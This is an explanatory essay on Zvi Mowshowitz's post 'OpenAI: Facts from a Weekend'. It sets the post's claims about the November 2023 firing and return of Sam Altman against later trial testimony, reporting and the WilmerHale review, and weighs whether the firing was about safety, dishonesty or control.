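# Zvi Mowshowitz's "OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend"

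## What the post is and what it set out to do

"OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend" is a list of 40 numbered points about a fight for control of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Zvi Mowshowitz published it on Monday 20 November 2023, on the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase* and on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long debated the dangers of advanced AI. Three days earlier, OpenAI's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said little about why, except that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, most of the staff had joined investors and executives in trying to make the board take him back.

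That morning, OpenAI had its third chief executive in three days, Emmett Shear, who had earlier run the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced overnight that Altman would be joining it. Employees were signing a letter in which they threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. Mowshowitz counted 505 signatures, about two thirds of the staff. By mid-afternoon the figure was above 95 percent, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Altman did not get his job back until Tuesday night, so Mowshowitz was writing partway through the events and had to guess how they would end.

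Mowshowitz, who was not a reporter in the usual sense, first became known for playing the card game Magic: The Gathering. The biographical entry *Zvi Mowshowitz* lists him in the game's Hall of Fame class of 2007. Some of his later readers found him through his posts on COVID. In the podcast interview *Bet on it*, Patrick McKenzie asked how to describe him professionally, and Mowshowitz settled on "public intellectual" and "rogue journalist about AI". He usually publishes five posts a week, one of them a very long roundup of AI news. On his newsletter's about page, he warns readers that he often corrects posts after publishing them and cannot fully check every fact at the speed he works.

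Mowshowitz sympathized with people who worry about existential risk, the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes control from it. He covers the subject every week, and three weeks after the post he wrote an opinion piece for Vox titled "We're still in a fight for survival when it comes to AI safety". The Nonlinear Library, which turns writing from "the Rationalist and EA communities" into audio, released a recording of the post. EA is effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members work on existential risk. Two of the directors who fired Altman had ties to the movement. Because Mowshowitz shared the board's fears about AI, his harsh criticism of its conduct is more telling than it would be from one of Altman's investors.

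### The company and its board

The board's power to fire Altman is hard to understand without knowing OpenAI's unusual structure, which Mowshowitz set out in a diagram and three sentences before the first numbered point. A few days later, the newsletter writer Max Read explained it more fully in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*.

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power and researchers they needed. So the nonprofit set up a company under it that could raise money from investors and give shares to employees. The company was "capped-profit", meaning that there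 was a limit on each investor's return. Microsoft invested $1 billion soon afterwards, supplied the computers and received a licence to the technology. The licence excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it.

The nonprofit's board, rather than the investors, still governed the company beneath it and could hire and fire the chief executive. The board owed its duty to the mission, which in Mowshowitz's words stood "over and above any duties to shareholders of secondary entities". OpenAI had also warned investors that it was under no obligation ever to make a profit. The financial columnist Matt Levine illustrated what this could mean with a fable, which Simon Willison quoted on his blog on the day of the post. In Levine's story, the board pays the investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to running OpenAI for humanity. The investors wail, but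 they have no legal recourse because they had agreed to this.

Six people sat on the board on the morning of Friday 17 November. Three of them worked at OpenAI:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Greg Brockman, the president, who also chaired the board
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist

The other three, the independent directors, did not:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
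- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had run a robotics company
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

All three insiders were co-founders and had worked together for years. Read remarked that Altman could lose a vote only if Brockman or Sutskever voted against him. Sutskever did, joining the three independent directors to make four votes out of six. The announcement removed Altman from the board and Brockman as its chair. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (Tsai, 2023) quoted it the same day. Brockman was supposed to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours. The board now consisted of the four who had voted for the firing.

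In point 7, Mowshowitz noted an oddity in these numbers. He wrote that the board of such a charity must usually have a majority of people the organisation does not employ, but only three of OpenAI's six directors fit that description. OpenAI instead claimed that a majority of its directors had no financial stake in the company. It reached that majority only by counting Altman, who held no equity.

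### From the Gettysburg Address to a list

The post opens with a parody of the Gettysburg Address, the speech of 19 November 1863 in which Abraham Lincoln called the American Civil War a test of whether a nation founded on an idea could survive. "Approximately four GPTs and seven years ago", Mowshowitz wrote, OpenAI's founders brought forth a new entity, dedicated to the proposition that "all men might live equally when AGI is created". (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models, which had reached GPT-4.) He asked whether OpenAI, now in the middle of "a great corporate war", could survive too. The parody implies that the weekend was a test of what the founders had set up, and more than a quarrel over who should run it.

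The subtitle, "You win, or we all die", is blunter. It alters a line from the television series *Game of Thrones*, in which a queen warns that those who play for the throne win or die. Mowshowitz's version refers to existential risk by having everyone die, not just the losing player. Neither opening is neutral, and a reader who thinks AI is a useful but ordinary technology has reason to object before reaching the first fact.

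The tone then becomes more sober. "We should not pretend that we know more than we do", Mowshowitz wrote, and he promised to do his best "to stick to a compilation of the key facts" and leave the reactions for later posts. Under the heading "Just the Facts, Ma'am", he listed in numbered points what was known "for sure, or at least close to sure". The first five points deal with Friday. Points 6 to 22 are mostly about the directors, Altman and the reaction online, and points 23 to 36 follow events from the first attempts to reinstate Altman up to Monday morning. In the last four, Mowshowitz says how little anyone yet knew and wishes everyone well.

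The points fall into four kinds, with some overlap.

| Kind of point | One example | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| Reported events | The board fired Altman at 3:28pm Eastern time on Friday, in a video call without Brockman (point 1) | Bloomberg reported late on Sunday that Mira Murati, the temporary chief executive, wanted to rehire Altman (point 28) |
| Quoted documents | The board's announcement of the firing (point 4) | The employees' letter, in full (point 36) |
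| Background on people | Sutskever helped to lead OpenAI's Superalignment team and was very worried about existential risk (point 15) | Altman was looking for tens of billions of dollars from Saudi investors to start a chip company (point 16) |
| The author's own judgements | The board "massively botched" the removal (point 10) | Shear was "a truly excellent pick" as chief executive (point 29) |

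The quoted documents have held up best. Readers can use them without trusting Mowshowitz, and the employees' letter is evidence of what the staff said, whatever one thinks of their reasons. The reported events depend on the press and on Twitter posts from that weekend, and he named the outlet or gave the time in only some cases.

### Where the judgements come in

At least five points are verdicts, despite the promise. In point 10, Mowshowitz noted that the board had said almost nothing in public and was "willing to outright say" that the directors had planned the removal badly, whatever their reasons. He added that if they had good reasons, they needed to share them. In point 29, he reported the hiring of Shear and endorsed it, saying he could not think of a clearly better choice if the board needed an outsider who took existential risk seriously. He also said that he knew "a bit about him".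 Both verdicts are clearly labelled as opinion, and a reader can skip them without missing any facts.

Points 18 and 20 are harder to separate out. Point 18 is about Altman's skill at "power games such as fights for corporate control". Mowshowitz credited him with earning his employees' loyalty over the years and using "strong strategic ambiguity", and finished with "Hand very well played." He cited no source for this. It may well be right, but it is a theory about why hundreds of people signed a letter, and many of them would have given another reason, such as the board's refusal to explain itself or the money they stood to lose. In point 20, Mowshowitz reported a common view among technology investors that the firing would permanently discredit effective altruism and all concern about AI safety. He added that the New York Times had this backwards and that "Whatever else this is, it's a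 disaster." He did not say for whom, but the context suggests he meant people who shared his worries.

Point 40 is the most generous judgement and the least secure. "Based on what we know", Mowshowitz wrote, "there are no villains in the actual story that matters here", only people under great stress with different information and different beliefs about what would lead to good outcomes. But the board's one stated charge was that Altman had misled it, and Mowshowitz could not tell that Monday whether this was true. He had said in the previous point that there was "still a ton we do not know". "Based on what we know" makes the claim technically defensible, but it reads more like a plea for calm than a finding. He later changed his view. His verdict in the introduction to *OpenAI #16*, in 2026, was "No trust", and he gave the first part of that post to OpenAI's history, prompted by an 18,000-word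 New Yorker article on Altman's trustworthiness.

Mowshowitz worded some opinions as facts. In point 11, he wrote that "we do know" the board felt Altman was moving too fast and with too little concern for safety, but he cited nothing to support this. A LessWrong reader said the claim seemed plausible but asked whether anyone had proof, having seen "basically nothing concrete". The question was fair, because the board's reasons were what people most wanted to know, and this claim goes further beyond what Mowshowitz could show than any other in the list.

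The post is still not partisan. In his five verdicts, Mowshowitz blames the board, admires Altman's tactics, praises the board's new chief executive and excuses everyone's motives. His view of what was at stake shows his loyalties more than his assignment of blame does.

### How readers took it

The LessWrong version drew about 130 comments. One reader loved "how short this post is" and asked for more like it alongside his usual enormous ones. Under the newsletter version, a subscriber who had read Mowshowitz since the pandemic found the post more informative and useful than anything in the media, "mainstream or otherwise". Both were admirers, so their praise is little evidence of accuracy, but it shows that they had been missing a single page, in rough order, by someone willing to admit ignorance. Because the points were numbered, a commenter could also go straight to point 14, on rumours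 of a secret technical breakthrough, and argue about that alone.

Mowshowitz later made corrections, as the about page had said he might. The LessWrong copy gives 505 signatures out of 700 employees. In the newsletter edition, he changed the total number of employees to 770 and added that the number of signatures had reportedly reached about 650.

The comments became an unplanned record of later leaks. The day after the post, one LessWrong user began adding excerpts from each new leak, starting with a New York Times report of a quarrel between Altman and Toner, followed by pieces from the Wall Street Journal, the New Yorker, Time and the Washington Post. The same user was still adding to the thread in September 2024, when Murati left OpenAI. The comments therefore contain much of what the post lacks. They need to be read with some care, since the leaks came largely from unnamed people with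 an interest in the outcome, and the user who collected them mixed in his own confident interpretation, which was hostile to Altman.

Read's guide covers the same days for people who had never heard of Altman. Read told them that this was not "an important story", though it was an extremely funny one. Many of the details are the same, including the heart emojis. Read knew by then that Altman had come back, and explained the company and its directors far better. Mowshowitz expected readers to know already what "p(doom)" meant (a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe), but he was more exact about times and wording, and slower to suggest a cause. In a four-sentence summary, Read calls the reasons for the firing "still somewhat vague", but says they seemed to come down to a feeling that Altman was neglecting safety.

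Mowshowitz and Read disagreed most about whether the weekend's events mattered. Read had sensible reasons to doubt it, because OpenAI had never made a profit and was one of many companies working on similar technology. But Mowshowitz judged better. In the spring of 2026, lawyers in an Oakland courtroom were still questioning witnesses under oath about that weekend, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit business.

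## The weekend's events in the post and in later evidence

Mowshowitz got most of the weekend's events right, but he could not have known that Monday how large a part Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had played in Altman's firing. In the post, she learns of it the night before, becomes temporary chief executive and tries to bring Altman back. Witnesses in Musk v. Altman have since described her as one of the main sources of the case for firing him.

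Here are the post's main factual claims, with what has come out since. Times are Eastern unless marked otherwise.

| Claim in the post | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The board fired Altman at 3:28pm on Friday | Directors signed the papers on Thursday and told Altman at about 3pm on Friday | Probably the time of the announcement |
| Microsoft got one minute of warning | One unnamed person told a reporter so | Plausible, thinly sourced |
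| Murati was the only other person known to have had advance notice | Brockman's account agrees, but she had also supplied material against Altman | True, but misses her role |
| The board faced 5pm Pacific deadlines on Saturday and Sunday | Nothing in the reported testimony either way | Unconfirmed |
| Talks stalled over a new board and a statement clearing Altman | Altman's texts show a dispute over the new board | Half confirmed |
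| The board hired Emmett Shear as chief executive | Shear announced it himself | Right, though the job was interim |
| Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft | Microsoft announced it, but both went back to OpenAI | Accurate report of a plan that lapsed |
| Sutskever regretted his part | He testified that he changed sides to save the company | Right, but he did not withdraw his allegations |

### The firing

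On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. Mowshowitz could not have known about this document, which Field (2026) described along with other evidence from the trial in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, a report for The Verge.

The best timeline of the next few hours is Brockman's, which he posted on Friday and Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) printed in full. On Thursday night, Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. Sutskever texted Brockman at 12:19pm and at 12:23pm sent him a link to a second call, where Brockman learned he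 had lost his board seat. OpenAI published its announcement "around the same time".

Brockman didn't give a time zone, but OpenAI is in San Francisco, where noon is 3pm Eastern. Mowshowitz's time of 3:28pm is almost half an hour after Altman's call began and five minutes after Brockman received his link, so it fits the announcement much better than the firing. The slip is minor, but it makes the decision look more sudden than it was, since the directors had signed the papers the day before.

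The same Axios article attributes the claim about Microsoft to one unnamed person familiar with the situation. The claim fits with how few people the board told, but Mowshowitz repeated it as fact.

### Murati's part before Friday

Mowshowitz wrote that Murati was "the only other person we know was told", and Brockman's timeline supports him, since in it the rest of the management team found out only afterwards. Mowshowitz was wise to include "we know", because Murati had been complaining about Altman's management for more than a year, and some of her complaints had reached the board.

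Field described a document of 30 September 2022 in which Murati listed her criticisms, apparently for Altman to read. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was causing chaos, and that the company talked about focus while trying to do everything fast. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. Later, by some accounts, she gave Sutskever screenshots, records of text messages and allegations about how Altman had run Y Combinator, the start-up investor he led before OpenAI. Sutskever used such material in his memo to the independent directors. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the board materially advanced the board's own concerns.

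It is less clear whether Murati wanted Altman gone. Sutskever testified on 11 May 2026 that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* gives a milder account of the same testimony, in which the two had talked for a long time about Altman's leadership and had also discussed removing him.

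Murati herself testified, in a video the court had heard five days earlier, that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive. But she also said that he was at times deceptive with her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She could have held these complaints and still wanted him to stay, but if Sutskever's account is right, she knew they might lead to his removal.

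She had said less in public before the trial. Fortune (2024) noted that she had denied a New York Times report that she complained to the board about Altman's management. In June 2026, she said that the board had asked her for feedback, and that she had given it and stood by it. She may have been denying that she was the one who approached the board. Even so, anyone who had read only the denial would have badly underestimated her part in the firing.

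### The weekend talks

By Saturday, investors and executives were pressing the board to take Altman back. Mowshowitz reported two 5pm Pacific deadlines for the directors to resign, and said they had agreed in principle to do so. The talks had then stalled over who would replace them and whether they would have to make a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. Such a statement could have been legally risky after what they had said on Friday.

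The best evidence on the later talks is a set of 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. In one, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told D'Angelo that it would not work and that they needed to start preparing a "plan b". This exchange supports the post's account of the dispute over a new board. Mowshowitz had left open what Microsoft was doing in the talks, and the exchange partly settles this by showing that Nadella was negotiating on Altman's side.

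Altman also asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If he was describing them fairly, they had at least considered reversing their decision, as the press reported. The texts Field quoted contain nothing about a statement to clear him. In the statement it did issue that Sunday, the board stood "firmly" by the firing and blamed Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency". Murati seems to have meant this statement when she told Nadella she was not putting her name on it.

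By then, she was openly working for Altman's return. Bloomberg reported that she aimed to rehire him, but the texts suggest she already had. In them, Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, and she said yes. She also told Altman what was happening in the board's meeting, which the directors did not want him to join.

CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that one exchange between Altman and Murati became a joke during the trial. Altman asked whether things were "directionally good or bad", and Murati answered, "Directionally very bad." The directors had explained their reasons to her and wanted a new chief executive in place that night. When Altman asked who it was, she replied, "New guy is rando twitch guy," meaning Shear.

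Field put this exchange at about 2:30am on Monday, which is hard to reconcile with other reports. According to Fortune (2023), Sutskever told staff about Shear on Sunday night, and The Information published the news minutes after Bloomberg's story about Murati. The post timed that story at 11:16pm, so Shear's name was probably public before midnight. The most likely explanation is that the court exhibit uses universal time, which would put the exchange at about 9:30pm Eastern on Sunday, before the news came out.

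Toner sharply criticized Murati's conduct that weekend. She testified that Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and had failed to see that her own support could have made it legitimate. Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also said Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the firing.

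Murati was the first to sign the employee letter, in which employees complained that the board had replaced her "against the best interests of the company". On Monday, a reader would have taken her for a capable deputy whom the board had pushed aside. But according to Toner, the board had relied on her evidence and then lost her support.

### Anthropic, and then Shear

The board approached other candidates before Shear. According to Gizmodo, Nat Friedman, former head of the software site GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, had reportedly turned the job down. The directors had also talked to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, a newsletter for The Information, reported that they had approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about merging the two companies. The proposal was part of an effort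 to persuade him to replace Altman, and it did not get far.

In a deposition (sworn testimony before a trial) in October 2025, Sutskever said that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call on Saturday or Sunday. A second call followed with Anthropic's leaders, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever opposed the merger. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Reuters reported that he confirmed at trial that the remaining directors had met with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership.

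Toner rejected Sutskever's account on social media soon after the deposition came out. Marketing AI Institute, which reported her reply, had said the deposition identified her as the person who suggested the merger. But Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Mowshowitz later wrote that he found Toner's correction highly credible. He thought the merger was a very brief idea, unconnected to the reasons for the firing.

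The talks almost certainly took place, since both Palazzolo's report and Sutskever's sworn testimony describe them. It is much less clear who started them and who wanted them. Sutskever did not clearly remember who started them, and Toner had reason to object to a story that made the firing look like a favor to a competitor. If the talks had been public on Monday, Mowshowitz would have had more trouble presenting the directors as people with no plan, because they had at least one, and it was far more drastic than hiring a new chief executive.

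Shear wrote in his announcement, which Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reprinted, that he had received the call that day and accepted the job after "just a few hours". He had left Twitch after the birth of his son and had been happily avoiding full-time work. The job was interim, which Mowshowitz left out when he praised the choice. Gizmodo confidently inferred that the board had picked Shear for his fears about AI, but the two earlier refusals suggest that the directors were also short of candidates. Staff greeted his appointment with an obscene emoji on the company's Slack.

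### Microsoft's offer and Sutskever's reversal

The post puts Nadella's announcement that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft at 2:53am on Monday. VentureBeat put it just before midnight, which is the same moment in Pacific time. Mowshowitz had good reason to report the move as settled, because Nadella had announced it, Brockman had confirmed it and Altman had reposted it with the words "the mission continues". But Altman's texts about a "plan b" suggest the move was a fallback while he and his allies kept trying to reverse the firing. Murati told him she was "hoping Satya can help undo this".

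Sutskever publicly expressed regret at 8:15 that morning. The post quotes him and wisely doesn't try to explain his regret, since he explained it only later, under oath. Sutskever testified that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend. At first, he did not know about Microsoft's plan to take in OpenAI's staff or about the employees' revolt, according to CTech. He had not expected staff to feel strongly about the firing either way. When he understood the situation, he signed the letter calling for Altman's return. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said.

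Sutskever's regret was about the damage to OpenAI. At trial he confirmed that his memo had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and he said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. This testimony counts against reading his post that Monday as an admission that the case against Altman had been weak, though it was easy to read it that way at the time, especially when Altman answered it with three hearts.

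Early on Monday, Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". He asked, "For real this time?" She replied, "It seems so," explaining that Sutskever had signed "our petition".

### The terms of Altman's return

Almost two days later, overnight on 21–22 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new board that included the economist Larry Summers. Taylor was one of the two people the employee letter had suggested. Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

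The letter had demanded that every director resign, but one stayed, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at first. There was to be an investigation instead of the statement clearing Altman that had held up the talks. Shear, who had been interim CEO for about two days, wrote that the outcome had "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders", according to Fortune (2023).

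Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter*, she defended her conduct. Chang read her Toner's remark about the wind and asked what would have happened if she had acted differently. "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded," Murati said. She said she had accepted the interim job when the board offered it and changed course when she realised that the board's decision could be catastrophic for the company. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* observed that she sidestepped the question when Chang asked whether people should trust Altman.

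The danger was real, since almost the whole staff had threatened to leave, but Murati was partly responsible for it. Employees might have reacted differently if she, the colleague they were rallying behind, had told them on Friday what she had told the board. Her defence explains why she helped to bring Altman back, but not why she kept this from her team. She came closest to explaining it when she said that, in hindsight, there had been no transition plan and not "much thought put into transparency, bringing the team along".

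## Whether Altman was fired over safety, dishonesty or control

Three of Mowshowitz's points address whether concern for safety lay behind the firing, and they are not easy to reconcile. In point 11, he claimed without a source that the board thought Altman was moving too fast, with too little concern for safety and too much focus on consumer products, while founding other companies. In point 17, he denied that this was a pure "doomer vs. accelerationist" story, meaning a fight between people who expect AI to end in catastrophe and people who want to build it as fast as possible. Altman had told Congress that he took existential risk seriously, signed a public letter about it and helped create the structure that gave the board its power over him. In point 29, Mowshowitz quoted Shear, who wrote that he had checked the board's reasons before taking the job and that it had not removed Altman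 over "any specific disagreement on safety".

All three can be true if the directors worried about Altman's speed but fired him for something else. Point 11 is still the weakest, since Shear had at least spoken to the directors. Some readers focused on the word "specific". One argued that Shear would have ruled out safety entirely if he honestly could, so it must have played some part. Another suggested that there had been a general disagreement that, in Sutskever's view, affected safety.

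This is ingenious, but Shear also wrote that the board's reasoning was "completely different from that", which is odd to add if safety was a large part of it. His wording may not deserve so much study anyway, because he had accepted the job within hours, and two days after the post Mowshowitz wrote that even Shear had been unable to get a full explanation from the board.

### The case for safety

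Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel gave the fullest early version of the safety explanation in The Atlantic that November. They interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. In their account, Altman and Brockman pushed for more commercial products while Sutskever grew worried that OpenAI was neglecting its mission. The release of GPT-4 also frustrated staff working on making AI systems do what people intend. Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought their reporting strongly supported the theory that the firing came from deep disagreements over how to balance speed to market with caution.

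Hao later interviewed many more people for a book, *Empire of AI*. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an article adapted from it, in which Sutskever tells three directors that he doesn't think Altman is the person who "should have the finger on the button for AGI". This is probably the best piece of evidence for the safety explanation. But Sutskever was objecting to Altman himself controlling AGI, and he could have felt the same about a chief executive who moved slowly and misled people.

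A review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of OpenAI's new board hired in December 2023, is evidence against this. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of their findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or security, OpenAI's finances or "the pace of development". If that is right, some directors may well have had the worry described in point 11, but it was not their reason for firing him.

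There are reasons to doubt the review. The deal that brought Altman back also created the new board, which had a strong interest in closing the matter. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation reported that the review kept to narrow questions, and Mowshowitz concluded that the review was "mostly fake". The lawyers interviewed Sutskever, but he said he was too far removed from the process to judge its integrity.

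Even so, some findings were awkward for the people who had commissioned the review. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's announcement "accurately recounted" its reasons, so the phrase "not consistently candid" was not a cover for something else. The new chair, Bret Taylor, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But the lawyers also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the board had acted hastily, without making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

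The review is also evidence against the theory, discussed that weekend, that OpenAI had made a secret technical breakthrough. Altman had encouraged this theory by saying in October that he had recently been in the room when researchers pushed back "the frontier of discovery". In point 14, Mowshowitz mentioned speculation about a system called Gobi and a joke that OpenAI had already reached its goal, then said there was "no concrete evidence".

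A commenter under the post linked the theory to Microsoft's licence, which excluded AGI, so a dispute among directors over whether a new model qualified would have had a great deal of money at stake. The theory would explain both the haste and the silence, but Sutskever, who as chief scientist was well placed to know of a breakthrough, gave quite different reasons under oath, and Mowshowitz was right to treat the rumour with caution.

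### The case for dishonesty

The directors who have testified mostly give the same reason the board gave when it fired Altman. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause". She and her colleagues had spoken of a pattern of behavior related to Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In recorded testimony played to jurors, a former director who had voted against Altman accused him of fostering a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

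The most detailed statement of the charge is the Sutskever memo. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from 1 October 2025, Sutskever had been telling the independent directors about his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He then assembled the 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of persistently lying, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He testified that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

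Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, and used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman, and Musk's lawyers complained that they had not received it.

Much of the memo consists of small things. Sutskever said he had wanted to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". In one episode, Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another, Dario Amodei, who was then still at OpenAI, wanted to run all its research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these terms. That complaint is about indecision and hardly counts as an accusation of lying.

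Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reached a similar view of the material in 2026. They found no single decisive piece of evidence, only many alleged deceptions that a reader might dismiss one at a time, such as offering the same job to two people. The case is hard to judge from outside because a long record of small lies can justify firing someone, but a hostile colleague can also make a long record of ordinary confusion look like a pattern of dishonesty.

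OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, challenged the memo's sources. Sutskever agreed that most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots had come from Murati. He had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior, but he knew this only from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and he never asked Brockman about a claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" him. "It didn't occur to me," he said. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me."

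The memo suggested several people for the directors to talk to, but Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had done so. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. These serious admissions support WilmerHale's complaint that there was no full inquiry. But they cast more doubt on the board's method than on its conclusion, because Toner and the other directors had dealt with Altman themselves and Murati has now repeated some of her charges under oath.

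### A lie about a safety review

One of those charges shows why dishonesty is so hard to separate from safety. OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal panel, reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman once told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need its review. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reported that she checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

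This appears to be an episode from the Sutskever memo, which has a section about Altman lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the safety board. Sutskever had believed Murati, and at his deposition he could not say whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, ever went through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. Her testimony is much better evidence than his, though it still comes from one person, who now runs a competing company. Altman could also have misunderstood Kwon.

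The New Yorker reported another case. An employee took McCauley aside after a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required safety review. Altman had just spent hours briefing the directors without mentioning it.

When more of this came out in 2025, some of Mowshowitz's readers changed their minds. One commented on his follow-up that year that some of what Altman had been less than candid about concerned AI safety, and that this made it worse than, say, financial trickery. The same reader remembered assurances at the time of the firing that safety had nothing to do with it. Another went further, saying the quarrel was factional after all, because Altman had undermined the safety board in particular.

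The first reader had the stronger argument. A director can be alarmed by a false statement about a safety review without thinking that the model is dangerous, so WilmerHale could truthfully report that product safety was not the reason for the firing. The board depended on Altman to tell it what OpenAI was building and how carefully. For directors who feared AGI, a chief executive whose word they couldn't trust was a safety problem even if every product so far was harmless. Sutskever's remark about the finger on the button makes most sense read this way. The second reader's version needs evidence that Altman deceived people about safety more than about other things, but the memo, which covers job offers and rivalries, suggests that he was accused of deceiving them about nearly everything.

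### Altman's answer

Altman denied the charge in testimony on 12 May 2026, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and speaking of "misunderstandings", according to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He called his removal an "incredible betrayal". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that." Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported this exchange.

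Molo was asking on behalf of Musk, who wanted the court to remove Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) observed that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. The jury therefore heard a lot about the worst moments of Altman's career from lawyers who had looked for them. That calls for caution about the overall impression, but it doesn't make any one answer false, and Sutskever had held his opinion of Altman long before the lawsuit.

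Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, offered a warmer defence after the deposition came out. He wrote that he was pained by the "tawdry, extreme stuff" people would believe about Altman, and predicted that history would find him "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Achiam worked for Altman, but he had recently criticised some of OpenAI's legal tactics in public, so he was not simply repeating the company's position. However, he vouched for Altman's character without answering any particular allegation.

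"Misunderstandings" fairly describes some of what is in the memo. The word is harder to apply to the cases where people compared what Altman had told each of them, as Murati did with Kwon and the directors did that autumn over Toner.

### Toner's paper and the fight for control

In October 2023, Toner and her colleagues Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI, for instance by making commitments that require sacrifices. *Decoding Intentions* compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back its own chatbot, and said that the release of ChatGPT had set off a race. Mowshowitz, who follows the field for a living, could not remember seeing the paper when it came out.

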